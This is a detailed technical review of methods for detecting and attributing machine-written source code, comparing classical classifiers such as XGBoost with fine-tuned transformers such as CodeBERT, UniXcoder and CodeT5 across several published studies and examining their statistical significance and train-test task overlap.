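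The number of epochs is informative only together with the size of the training set. Gurioli and colleagues trained each of their single-language detectors for 15 epochs, but on only 752 snippets. One epoch on the SemEval detection data covers 500,000 files, or 31,250 updates at a batch size of 16.

When class sizes are very uneven, a common remedy is to multiply each file's loss by a weight for its class. Ispas and Nisioi used w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), where n is the number of training files in the class and β is 0.9995. They credit these weights with preventing their model from labelling nearly everything as human. This is doubtful because the weight for the smallest class, with 1,968 files, is only 1.6 times the weight for the 442,000 human files, whereas weighting by inverse frequency would make the ratio about 225. They did not test the model without the weights. Their CodeBERT reached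 a macro-F1 of 0.392 on the test set, while Chauhan and Nur's unweighted CodeBERT got 0.086, but something else about the training probably explains most of that gap.

### Choosing a model to start from

| Base model | Size | Context length (tokens) | Pretraining material |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110M parameters | 512 | general text |
| CodeBERT | 125M | 512 | code in six languages and its documentation |
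| GraphCodeBERT | 125M | 512 | the same kind of pairs, plus data flow |
| UniXcoder | 125M | 1,024 | code, comments and syntax trees |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 12 layers | built for 512, can run at 2,048 | general text |
| Longformer | 12 layers | 4,096 | general text |
| ModernBERT | 149M or 396M | 8,192 | text and code |
| CodeT5+ | 220M or 770M, decoder included | 512 or 1,024 in these detectors | code and text |
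| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5B | 32,000 | text and code |

BERT was trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. RoBERTa was trained the same way on about ten times as much text, and CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder all share its architecture. CodeBERT was also trained to detect tokens that had been replaced with plausible substitutes. GraphCodeBERT was trained to predict where each variable's value comes from, for instance that `total += n` depends on `n` and on the earlier `total`. Longformer compares each token mostly with its neighbours, which avoids the quadratic growth in compute that standard attention requires as inputs get longer.

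CodeT5+ has an encoder that processes input and a decoder that generates output. A detector doesn't need to generate anything, so Bisztray and colleagues removed the decoder from the 770M version. This left somewhat less than half of the 770 million parameters, because each decoder layer has an extra attention step. The resulting model, CodeT5-Authorship, was their most accurate detector, at 95.4% on C code from five generators. CodeT5-JSA, a related model for JavaScript by Tihanyi and colleagues, reached 88.5% on code from twenty generators.

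Ispas and Nisioi fine-tuned four code models on the SemEval tasks. For detection, macro-F1 on the test set was 0.737 with CodeBERT, 0.730 with GraphCodeBERT, 0.727 with the 220M CodeT5+ and 0.669 with UniXcoder. For attribution, UniXcoder scored highest at 0.422, while the others scored between 0.385 and 0.392. They conclude that the pretraining objective matters more than size. I'd be cautious about that because the attribution runs were unequal. UniXcoder had twice the context length of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and averaged three separately trained copies, while CodeT5+ trained for a single epoch.

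How a model is trained may matter more than which base model is used. Chauhan and Nur reported 0.845 on the detection test with UniXcoder, the weakest of the four base models in Ispas and Nisioi's comparison, after adding training methods meant for unseen languages. The difference from Ispas and Nisioi's result is more than twice the spread between the four base models, though its size is uncertain because some of Chauhan and Nur's figures don't agree with one another, as noted earlier.

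### Adapting a generative model with LoRA

Generative models such as Qwen2 learned to predict the next token, so each token's vector contains no information about later tokens. The start marker's vector is therefore useless for classification, and detectors normally use the last token's vector instead.

These models are also too large for most groups to fine-tune in full. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of the matrices:

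W′ = W + (α / r) · AB

If W is a d × d matrix, A is d × r and B is r × d. For d = 4,096 and r = 64, W has 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together have about 524,000, or 3% as many. Either A or B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The constant α scales the correction. Bisztray and colleagues used this method to turn Qwen2-1.5B into a classifier, updating about 1% of its parameters.

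In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) used LoRA with r = 64 and α = 16, which multiplies the correction by α/r = 0.25. They also stored the frozen weights in 4 bits each, a combination known as QLoRA. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model then take about 13.5 GB, instead of 54 GB at the usual 16 bits.

Skurla and colleagues tried eight models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. At the usual threshold of 0.5, CodeGemma-7B, a code model, did best with a macro-F1 of 0.596, and Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model, came last with 0.480. When they flagged a file only if the model gave a probability of 1.0 that it was machine-written, Gemma's macro-F1 rose to 0.698, the best result. Softmax reaches exactly 1.0 only through rounding, so this threshold depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and I wouldn't expect it to carry over reliably to another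 setup.

Model size did little to predict the ranking. The 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored 0.564 even with the stricter threshold, behind two CodeGemma models a tenth its size. Ispas and Nisioi's best CodeBERT, with 125 million parameters, outscored all of these models on the same task, although its training was designed specifically for unseen languages.

### What pretraining supplies

A person has to think of each hand-made feature, whereas a pretrained encoder has already learned many regularities from unlabelled code and text. During fine-tuning, it only has to learn from the labelled files which of those regularities distinguish the classes.

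Xu and colleagues describe a Python function documented as "Add a request, response pair to this cassette", which the developer named `append` and ChatGPT named `add_request_response_pair`. Average name length captures part of that difference, but an encoder can also represent what the words mean and how they fit the surrounding code. In another pair, the human-written function called itself from inside its own error handler. CodeGPTSensor classified it correctly, and Xu and colleagues credit the detector's sensitivity to such quirks. They can't show that this was the reason, but a standard feature list would not include this pattern.

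The evidence that pretraining on code helps is weaker than I expected. In Bisztray and colleagues' test of telling GPT-4.1's code from GPT-4o's, CodeBERT reached 95.31% accuracy and RoBERTa 94.81%, a difference of eight programs out of 1,600, or 14 with the comments removed. DeBERTa-v3, which was pretrained on general text, beat CodeBERT with the same 512-token input (96.31%). Results on Xu and colleagues' much larger dataset were similar. The best of three RoBERTa text detectors, once fine-tuned on that dataset's code, had an F1 of 0.986 on Python and 0.947 on Java, compared with 0.985 and 0.949 for a fine-tuned CodeBERT.

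Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, found that the general-purpose ModernBERT outperformed encoders pretrained specifically for code. Their system came 5th in attribution and 6th in the four-class task. They also found that comments and other natural language in the files helped identify which family of models wrote them, which may be why a strong text model did so well. But ModernBERT's pretraining included some code, and its design is newer, so the result supports choosing a good modern encoder over an older code-specific one but doesn't show that code pretraining is useless.

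*CLAVE* (2026) measured the benefit of pretraining as a whole on a related problem, checking whether two files have the same author. Pretraining improved the AUC by 1.8%, while the choice of loss function improved it by between 0.2% and 2.8%.

### Contrastive training

Cross-entropy loss trains the model only to predict the right label. Contrastive training also pulls the vectors of files in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This is intended to make the boundary between classes easier to draw when human and machine code look very similar.

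CodeGPTSensor was an early test of fine-tuning a transformer to detect code written by a large language model. Xu and colleagues took documented Python and Java functions from open-source projects on GitHub and, in April 2023, had GPT-3.5 write a version of each from its description. This produced 288,508 Python pairs and 222,335 Java pairs, which add up to about 511,000, although the abstract gives a total of 550,000. They used 80% of the pairs for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

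Their loss works on three vectors at a time:

L = max(‖E − E⁺‖ − ‖E − E⁻‖ + 1, 0)

E is the vector of a function, E⁺ is a vector of the same class, and E⁻ is a vector of the other class. If E is 0.3 from E⁺ and 0.9 from E⁻, the loss is 0.4. The loss is zero when E⁻ is at least 1 farther from E than E⁺ is. To get E⁺, Xu and colleagues ran the same function through the encoder again with different random dropout, so their loss never directly pulls two different human functions together.

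| Detector | F1, Python | F1, Java |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPTSensor | 0.992 | 0.968 |
| CodeGPTSensor without the contrastive loss | 0.986 | 0.961 |
| GPTSniffer (CodeBERT), retrained on the same data | 0.985 | 0.949 |
| ZeroGPT, a commercial text detector | 0.157 | 0.326 |

Fine-tuning on code accounted for nearly all of the detector's performance, and the contrastive loss added 0.6 to 0.7 points. Xu and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so it's hard to say how much of that gain would remain with a different seed.

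The evaluation of CodeGPTSensor included no classical classifier, which is a serious gap. The human-written Python functions averaged 13.7 lines and 104 tokens, while those from GPT-3.5 averaged 8.1 lines and 57 tokens. A random forest could have used these differences in length, but nobody knows how close it would have come to CodeGPTSensor's performance.

Xu and colleagues later collected 376 functions from three Java projects created after 2022 and had GPT-3.5 write counterparts. CodeGPTSensor recognised about 84% of the machine-written functions but wrongly flagged about 19% of the human ones, whereas its precision and recall on the original Java test imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% there. The prompts had changed as well as the projects, since they now included each function's signature in addition to its description.

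Dihan and Muhtasim (2026), in *LLMSniffer*, started from GraphCodeBERT and removed all comments before training. They used a loss that compares each file with everything else in its batch:

L = Σᵢ (−1 / |P(i)|) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} ln [exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(zᵢ·z_a / τ)]

Here zᵢ is a file's vector scaled to length 1, and P(i) is the set of other files in the batch with the same label. This loss does pull the vectors of different human-written files together. The temperature τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a file has a similarity of 0.8 to the only other file of its class in the batch, and 0.6 and 0.5 to two files of the other class. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.93 at a temperature of 0.07, but only 0.39 at a temperature of 1.

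After this stage, Dihan and Muhtasim attached a classification head and trained with cross-entropy. They write that they continued to train the whole network, but their diagram's caption describes the encoder as frozen. Anyone reproducing the work would need to check the released code, because freezing the encoder would be a different method from fine-tuning the whole network.

They tested LLMSniffer on two small public datasets:

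| Dataset | Training files | Test files | Baseline accuracy | LLMSniffer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSniffer (test files from a different source) | 1,200 | 273 | 70% (CodeBERT) | 78% |
| Whodunit | 1,278 | 318 | 91% (XGBoost, 140 features) | 94.65% |

The gains amount to about 22 test files on GPTSniffer and 12 on Whodunit. LLMSniffer also used extra human-written code from two other collections to warm up its encoder, so the new loss may not be the only reason for the gains.

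Their ablation gives little evidence that the contrastive loss helped. GraphCodeBERT with contrastive training, a single linear layer and the comments left in scored 70% on GPTSniffer, no better than the baseline. The score improved only when they switched to a multi-layer head and removed the comments at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change mattered, or whether contrastive training was needed at all. They nonetheless take a plot of the vectors as confirmation that contrastive learning was the main cause of the improvement.

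The best evidence for the method comes from DroidDetect, where Orel and colleagues added a triplet loss to otherwise similar training. With two classes, this had almost no effect; the smaller model's weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, rose from 99.14 to 99.15. With hybrid code as a third class, the triplet loss raised the smaller model's score from 90.51 to 93.86, but the larger model's only from 94.07 to 94.43.

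## Head-to-head results on familiar kinds of code

Several teams have trained classical classifiers and transformers on the same labelled files and compared them on the same test files. The test code has the same languages, sources and generators as the training code, so the scores measure each method's performance under favourable conditions.

### Two and five generators writing C

Bisztray and colleagues built LLM-AuthorBench by filling in 300 templates for C programming tasks to get 4,000 prompts. They sent each prompt to eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. They removed exact duplicates and programs that would not compile. The finished dataset has 32,000 programs, 4,000 from each model, and cost about $350 to generate.

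The researchers trained the models on 80% of the programs and tested them on the other 20%. They describe no separate validation set, so they probably also used the test programs to make design choices. For CodeT5-Authorship, for example, they tried several activation functions and kept the one that performed best. This probably makes the published scores slightly too high, especially for their own model.

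In one experiment, Bisztray and colleagues tried to tell GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's, which they considered the hardest pair because both models come from OpenAI. In the other, they attributed programs to one of five models from different companies: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The table gives accuracy in percent, with comments left in the code. For transformers tested at several context lengths, it shows the best result.

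| Classifier | Two generators | Five generators |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-Authorship | 97.56 | 95.40 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 97.00 | 94.25 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 96.88 | 91.87 |
| Longformer | 96.19 | 95.00 |
| CodeBERT | 95.31 | 93.52 |
| BERT | 94.75 | 92.65 |
| XGBoost | 92.2 | 90.80 |
| Random forest | 90.4 | 88.00 |
| SVM, RBF kernel | 88.9 | 81.40 |
| SVM, linear | 86.4 | 74.60 |
| kNN | 83.5 | 71.40 |
| Single decision tree | 77.1 | 58.90 |

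Every transformer beat every classical method in both experiments. XGBoost came closest, 5.4 points behind the best transformer with two generators and 4.6 points behind with five. Bisztray and colleagues conclude that the transformers' advantage changes little as the number of possible authors grows. However, the two generators come from the same company and the five come from different companies, so the experiments differ in more than the number of generators.

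The choice of classical method matters much more than the choice of transformer. With five generators, the transformers are within 3.5 points of one another, while the classical methods differ by up to 32 points. A study that used only kNN as its classical method would have found a gap of 24 points instead of 4.6.

CodeT5-Authorship made 184 errors when attributing 4,000 test programs to five generators. Of these errors, 77 were on programs by DeepSeek-V3, which it mostly labelled as Llama's, Claude's or GPT-4.1's. It recognised about 90% of DeepSeek's programs and about 97% of the other four models' programs. Anyone interested in one generator needs the score for that class, since the average can hide a weak one.

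Bisztray and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had merely learned traces of OpenRouter, the service they had used to access the models. They got new programs directly from OpenAI, using new prompts, and report that the classifier attributed them with 99% and 100% "confidence". This is weak evidence, because a classifier can be confident and wrong, and they give neither its accuracy on these programs nor the number of programs.

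### Which gaps could be chance

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. If a classifier gets a share p of n test files wrong, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The test of GPT-4.1 against GPT-4o used 20% of 8,000 programs, or 1,600.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Errors in 1,600 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-Authorship | 97.56% | 39 | 0.39 points |
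| DeBERTa-v3 | 97.00% | 48 | 0.43 points |
| XGBoost | 92.2% | 125 | 0.67 points |

CodeT5-Authorship is 0.56 points ahead of DeBERTa-v3, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.39² + 0.43²) = 0.58. A gap of about one standard error can easily be chance, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about two. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.7 points, so DeBERTa-v3 may well be just as good. The lead over XGBoost is 5.4 points with a standard error of 0.77. That is seven standard errors, too many to be explained by chance in the choice of test files.

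Other gaps in the table are also too small to support a ranking. With five generators and 4,000 test programs, CodeT5-Authorship's lead of 0.4 points over Longformer is less than one standard error. Qwen2-1.5B, the largest model in the study, is only 1.7 standard errors ahead of XGBoost.

These standard errors are too small for two reasons. The formula treats the 1,600 programs as independent, although many answer the same task template. It also accounts only for variation from the choice of test files, not for the change in score from retraining the same transformer with a different random seed.

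The calculation also treats the two classifiers as if each had its own test files, when in fact both classified the same 1,600. McNemar's test uses that pairing. It ignores the files that both classifiers got right and those that both got wrong, because they carry no information about which classifier is better. It counts b, the files that only classifier A got wrong, and c, the files that only classifier B got wrong. If the two were equally good, these files would split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is

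χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Bisztray and colleagues report accuracies of 97.56% for CodeT5-Authorship and 97.00% for DeBERTa-v3. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on how many programs both models got wrong, which their tables don't show. If the models shared 20 errors, CodeT5-Authorship made 19 others and DeBERTa-v3 made 28, and the difference is not significant (χ² = 9² / 47 = 1.7). If they shared 37, the counts would be 2 and 11, and the difference would be significant (χ² = 9² / 13 = 6.2).

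With counts this small, it's safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. By that calculation, the difference would be significant only if the two classifiers shared at least 35 of CodeT5-Authorship's 39 errors, which seems unlikely for two different networks.

For XGBoost, the error totals are enough to bound the test statistic. The two classifiers' totals differ by 86, and the number of files that only one of them got wrong is at most 39 + 125 = 164, so the statistic is at least 86² / 164 = 45, however the errors overlap. Publishing the true label and each classifier's output for every test program would take little effort and would let readers run the test for any pair of classifiers.

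### Up to twenty generators writing JavaScript

Tihanyi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more generators. They wrote 250 tasks for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, such as a URL shortener with a local database. Twenty models from eight families each wrote ten programs for every task, giving 2,500 programs per model and 50,000 in total, all of which passed a syntax check. They trained the detectors on 80% of the programs and tested them on the other 20%, or 500 per model.

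In the C study, Bisztray and colleagues measured syntax trees, complexity and size for their classical methods, whereas Tihanyi and colleagues used only TF-IDF weights for at most 400 tokens. This more limited input may explain part of the gap between the classical methods and the transformers.

The table shows percent accuracy on unaltered JavaScript. The five-generator test used only OpenAI's GPT models, while the other two tests each used models from several companies.

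| Classifier | 5 generators | 10 generators | 20 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-JSA | 95.76 | 93.60 | 85.95 |
| Longformer | 94.28 | 93.62 | 86.79 |
| CodeBERT | 94.28 | 91.88 | 85.87 |
| BERT | 90.24 | 89.56 | 81.99 |
| XGBoost | 88.72 | 86.60 | 75.78 |
| Random forest | 86.24 | 81.20 | 68.25 |
| SVM, linear | 82.64 | 76.44 | 58.97 |
| Logistic regression | 80.40 | 73.82 | 56.43 |
| kNN | 71.32 | 60.74 | 48.03 |
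| Random guessing | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Longformer's published accuracy of 93.62% in the test with ten generators is probably a misprint for 92.62%, because its F1 is 92.65 and the other transformers' accuracy and F1 differ by at most 0.02 points in that test.

Tihanyi and colleagues give two scores for CodeT5-JSA with twenty generators: 88.5% in the abstract, which is the figure usually quoted, and 85.95% in the results table. The difference is probably due to numerical precision. They report that training with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers cut the time from 958 minutes to 111 and lowered accuracy by one to three points. The run in the table took 111 minutes, so the 88.5% probably comes from the slower run. The other transformers also trained with 16-bit numbers, so 85.95% is the right figure to compare with theirs. Longformer then did best with twenty generators, although its lead of 0.84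 points is only 1.7 standard errors.

XGBoost was again the best classical method, trailing the best transformer by 7.0 points with five or ten generators and by 11.0 with twenty. Between five generators and twenty, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Longformer, 13 for XGBoost, 18 for the random forest and 23 for kNN. With twenty generators, kNN was still 48% accurate, almost ten times as good as guessing.

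The columns differ in how closely related the models are, as well as in the number of classes. BERT reached 97.9% on five models from different companies but only 90.2% on five from OpenAI, so related models are harder to tell apart. This is probably why the transformers lost so little between five and ten generators. Most of BERT's errors in the OpenAI test came from confusing variants of one release, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

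The gap also looks different in relative terms. The last column in this table divides XGBoost's errors by those of the best transformer.

| Test | Best transformer | XGBoost | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, 2 generators | 97.56 | 92.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| C, 5 generators | 95.40 | 90.80 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| JavaScript, 5 generators | 95.76 | 88.72 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| JavaScript, 10 generators | 93.60 | 86.60 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
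| JavaScript, 20 generators | 86.79 | 75.78 | 11.0 | 1.8 |

In JavaScript, the transformers' lead in accuracy grows in percentage points as the number of generators rises. Over the same range, the classical models go from making 2.7 times as many errors as the transformers to 1.8 times as many. The difference in points matters to someone sorting 10,000 programs, because the better classifier gets 1,100 more of them right. But the transformers also make more errors as the list of possible generators gets longer.

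Not every transformer was clearly better than XGBoost. BERT was only 1.5 points ahead on the five OpenAI models, which is 1.75 standard errors on 2,500 test programs.

### Human and machine code in three languages

Neither of these datasets can show whether a person wrote the code, which is what a university or an employer usually wants to know. In *CoDet-M4*, Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on about 500,000 human-written and machine-written files in Python, Java and C++. They stripped out comments before training. The human code came from GitHub, the contest site Codeforces, and LeetCode and similar practice sites. The machine code came from GPT-4o and four open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

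For the classical methods, Orel, Azizov and Nakov started with more than 500 measurements, most of them frequencies of syntax-tree nodes, and kept those available for at least 80% of files. They trained CatBoost with 2,000 trees, a number chosen by a search on validation data, and trained the transformers for five epochs. For comparison, they also ran Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no labelled code because it measures how predictable a file is to a language model.

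The table shows results on about 47,000 test files. The attribution task had six classes, the five generators and "human".

| Classifier | Detection, macro-F1 | Attribution, macro-F1 | Attribution, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 98.65 | 66.33 | 79.35 |
| CodeT5 | 98.35 | 62.45 | 78.25 |
| CodeBERT | 95.70 | 64.80 | 77.65 |
| CatBoost | 88.78 | 45.42 | 66.19 |
| SVM | 72.19 | 27.63 | 49.70 |
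| Fast-DetectGPT | 62.03 | not tested | not tested |

The gap is wider than in the C and JavaScript studies. In detection, CatBoost made about eight times as many errors as UniXcoder, roughly 5,300 against 630. In attribution it made 1.6 times as many, so the transformers' relative advantage was again smaller on the harder task. In most of its attribution errors, UniXcoder confused CodeQwen1.5 and Nxcode, a further-trained version of CodeQwen1.5.

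The SVM did so badly that its setup is suspect. In attribution, it was less accurate than a detector that always answers "human", which would score 52%. Orel, Azizov and Nakov describe an SVM with an RBF kernel, but they justify how they trained it with a rule that normally applies to linear SVMs. It's therefore unclear which kind they ran, and the 72% is weak evidence of what a well-tuned SVM could do.

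The table shows detection accuracy by source, in percent, which helps explain where CatBoost loses. The third column is the accuracy of a detector that always gives the more common answer for that source.

| Source of test files | Machine-written share | Always the common answer | CatBoost | CodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode and similar sites | 92% | 91.9 | 90.69 | 96.47 | 99.38 |
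| Codeforces | 22% | 78.4 | 93.09 | 94.15 | 97.65 |
| GitHub | 29% | 71.4 | 83.79 | 96.19 | 98.74 |

CatBoost was one point behind CodeBERT on contest solutions and 12 points behind on GitHub functions. On the practice sites, it was less accurate than a detector that labels every file as machine-written, but it had a higher macro-F1 because it correctly identified some of the human-written files.

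Because of the uneven mix, a detector that recognised only a file's source and gave the more common answer for that source would be right about 80% of the time, which is higher than the SVM's score and not far below CatBoost's. Source is probably easier to recognise than authorship, since GitHub functions and contest programs look very different, so some of each classifier's accuracy may come from this shortcut. UniXcoder can't have relied on it alone, because it was at least 97% accurate within every source.

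The published results by source wrongly list CodeT5's accuracy on the practice sites as 67.09%. All four numbers in that row are identical to the SVM's results for Python, and CodeT5 could not have reached its overall accuracy of 98.35% with such a low score on a third of the files. Its results on the other sources imply that its accuracy on the practice sites was about 99%.

Programming language made little difference to UniXcoder, whose macro-F1 was between 98.2 and 99.0 on C++, Java and Python. CatBoost varied more, scoring 91.9 on C++, 88.8 on Java and 86.0 on Python. Orel, Azizov and Nakov suggest that the hand-made features suit some languages better than others.

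They also asked GPT-4o directly whether an AI had written a file. Even with examples in the prompt, its macro-F1 was at most 41.5, which is worse than guessing on balanced classes.

### Pretrained vectors with a classical classifier on top

Two studies compared a transformer with the hybrid approach, in which a classical classifier works on the vectors of a pretrained encoder. The older one, *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2024), used ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and StarCoder2, which are now several generations behind. Its human-written code, in Python, Java and C++, came from two collections of programming exercises and from functions on GitHub, and each model wrote its own versions.

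They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5, which is a large generative model rather than an encoder. For the classical models, they cut 30 code measurements down to eight that were not strongly correlated, and tuned eight kinds of classifier with a random search. They also trained the same kinds of classifier on vectors that CodeT5+ produced from a text version of each file's syntax tree. The table gives the macro-F1 for each generator.

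| Method | ChatGPT | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | StarCoder2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical classifier on CodeT5+ vectors | 89.80 | 72.97 | 82.10 | 85.33 | 82.55 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 81.79 | 68.60 | 88.22 | 82.26 | 80.22 |
| Gradient boosting on eight measurements | 78.28 | 72.41 | 75.57 | 73.67 | 74.98 |

The hybrid approach scored highest on average, and the fine-tuned model did best only on code by GPT-4. Suh and colleagues recommend the hybrid, but its 2.3-point lead could be due to chance because the test sets were small. They trained and tested separately on 24 combinations of source, language and generator, and half of the test sets had only about 33 files. An accuracy of 80% on 33 files has a standard error of seven percentage points, and averaging over the 24 sets reduces that to about 1.3 points. Gradient boosting on eight measurements scored 7.6 points below the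 hybrid, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

Results on such small sets can be misleading. Suh and colleagues tested GPTSniffer, which had been trained only on Java, without retraining it. It did badly almost everywhere, with an average macro-F1 of 45, but scored 100% on one set of 33 C++ files. GPTSniffer can't have overfitted to those files, as Suh and colleagues suggest it may have because there were so few, since it was never trained on them. A perfect score on 33 files is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

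*MultiAIGCD* (2025) compares SVMs trained on pretrained vectors with CodeBERTa, a small transformer pretrained on code, in Python, Java and Go. When language models had written the code from scratch, CodeBERTa's accuracy was 98.0% on Java, 94.4% on Python and 94.5% on Go, against 97.6%, 91.8% and 93.6% for the SVM with vectors from OpenAI's Ada model. The published F1 scores put the SVM ahead on Go, at 0.966 against 0.955, but this is another misprint, because the SVM's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.946.

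The ranking of the detectors changed when the machine code consisted of repairs to programs with runtime errors. All the detectors did much worse, because such files are partly written by humans. CodeBERTa and the SVM both scored about 72.5% on Python, but on Go the SVM scored 86.9% and CodeBERTa 79.4%. A strong general-purpose encoder can evidently make up for the simplicity of the classifier on top. The same kind of SVM reached only 64.0% with CodeT5+ vectors in place of Ada's.

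### Whitespace as evidence

The study most favourable to classical features is by Nirob and colleagues, who trained on 500,000 files and tested on 100,000. Their random forest on hand-made features reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for logistic regression on CodeBERT's vectors. With so many test files, the difference is more than seven standard errors and almost certainly real, but it is only six files in a thousand.

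The ranking depends on which errors matter. The two models' precision, F1 and accuracy imply that the random forest wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written files and logistic regression about 3%. An instructor worried about false accusations would prefer logistic regression, unless the forest did equally well at a stricter threshold.

Nirob and colleagues froze CodeBERT's weights, so their result doesn't show that a forest can match a fine-tuned transformer. They credit their data to the *Droid* collection by Orel and colleagues, but the sizes and the mostly-Python mix match the training and validation files of the SemEval competition. Chauhan and Nur's fine-tuned UniXcoder had a macro-F1 of 0.993 on those validation files. If the data are the same, UniXcoder would make about three quarters fewer errors than the forest, which fits the pattern in *CoDet-M4*.

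The title *Whitespaces Don't Lie* refers to the indentation and blank-line features, which ranked highest in the forest by how much they reduced impurity across all the splits. The estimated depth of the syntax tree came next. Nirob and colleagues suggest that people indent by habit, often without thinking, whereas models do it systematically.

An impurity ranking doesn't show whether machine code has more or fewer blank lines, or how much accuracy the forest would lose without whitespace features, because other features could make up for them. Nirob and colleagues didn't retrain the forest without the whitespace features or with those features alone. When *Whodunit* removed the easily changed features in a much smaller experiment, AUC fell by only 0.02.

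Average indentation reflects typing habits, but it also depends on the programming language and on how deeply the code is nested. The tab count is more purely a matter of habit. It probably helps detection because some people indent with tabs, while models writing Python nearly always use spaces.

In *CoDet-M4*, Orel and colleagues analysed their CatBoost detector with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that contributed to it. Blank lines were among the ten most influential features, and more of them pushed the prediction towards "machine". Models tend to separate the parts of a program with blank lines, which people often omit. Machine-written code also used more assignments and differed in the depth of its syntax trees. With comments removed, CatBoost still reached 88.8% using features like these.

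## Repeated tasks and surface cues that raise test scores

The scores in the last section come from test files that closely resemble the training files. In the C and JavaScript datasets, the programming tasks are almost certainly similar too. Some scores also depend on comments and leftover formatting, which are easy to delete.

### The same tasks in training and testing

Bisztray and colleagues used 300 templates, which produced an average of about 13 prompts each. One template asks for a bubble sort of an array with a random size from 1 to 100. The researchers removed exact duplicates but kept programs that differ only in formatting, comments, variable names or the order of statements, because they see such differences as signs of a model's style. The training set can therefore contain a program that sorts 40 numbers while the test set contains the same model's nearly identical program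 for 50 numbers.

Tihanyi and colleagues used no templates, but they gave every model the same 250 tasks ten times.

Neither paper mentions keeping all programs for a task on the same side of the split, so both 80/20 splits were probably random by file. The C test set has exactly 800 programs by DeepSeek-V3, a fifth of that model's 4,000. A random split balanced by generator would always give that number, but holding out whole templates would give it only by luck or careful planning.

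In a random split, each file has a 20% chance of going into the test set. A test program's task is new to the classifier only if all the other programs for that task went into the test set too. With n programs per task, the chance of that is about

0.2^(n − 1)

| Test | Programs per task or template | Chance that a test program's task is new | Training programs for that task by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
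| C, 2 generators | 27 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 |
| C, 5 generators | 67 | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10 |
| JavaScript, 5 generators | 50 | 10⁻³⁴ | 7 |
| JavaScript, 20 generators | 200 | 10⁻¹³⁹ | 7 |

The C figures are averages, and some templates may have produced more prompts than others. But even a template with two prompts would have ten programs in the five-generator experiment. If one of them is in the test set, the chance that the other nine are too is about one in two million.

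Every model answered every task about equally often, so a classifier that recognised only the task would do no better than guessing. But this overlap lets a classifier learn how each model solves each particular task. In a hypothetical example, GPT-4o might usually name the database table of a URL shortener `links`, while GPT-4.1 names it `urls`. A classifier could learn this difference from seven training programs by each model and use it on the test programs, but it wouldn't help with a different task, such as a login page.

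The published scores therefore measure how well a classifier detects model-written code on familiar tasks. They probably overstate how well it would work for an auditor examining code written for unknown purposes.

The overlap could also distort the comparison between classifiers, because some methods benefit from it more than others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which is about detecting false statements by language models, includes a clear example. Its dataset has several questions about each of many scientists. When the questions were split at random, a small neural network had an AUC of 0.904 and a competing method 0.917. When all the questions about one person stayed on the same side of the split, the neural network fell to 0.765 and the other method only to 0.908. A reader of the random-split results would have thought the two about equally good. (The change of split may not explain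 the whole drop, since the grouped score came from cross-validation and the random one from a single test set.)

*Refnd* (2026) describes a similar case with data on antimicrobial peptides, which are short protein fragments that kill microbes. A neural network clearly outperformed a linear model on a random split, but its lead disappeared when the split kept related peptides together.

Something similar could happen with code. A transformer with over 100 million adjustable weights can probably memorise more task-specific detail than XGBoost can extract from 400 token weights, so part of the transformers' lead may come from familiarity with the tasks. Testing this would require retraining both kinds of classifier on these datasets with whole tasks held out, which nobody has done.

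### The researchers' own checks

Both teams tested a classifier on some new tasks, mainly to rule out that it had learned traces of OpenRouter.

Bisztray and colleagues report only the classifier's confidence on their new programs, not its accuracy. The one example they print is a program that displays a single sentence. GPT-4o's version has two comments and GPT-4.1's has none, so the classifier could have told them apart by the comments alone. The check on new programs covers only these two models, and there is no equivalent for the test with five generators.

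In a more informative check, Tihanyi and colleagues collected 500 new JavaScript programs directly from OpenAI, for tasks absent from the training data. CodeBERT, trained on code from five generators, scored only 1% to 2% below its earlier result.

With 500 programs, the standard error of an accuracy around 93% is about 1.1 points, so the true drop could be from zero to about four points. The new programs were also Node.js back-end programs, so the check provides little evidence about other kinds of code.

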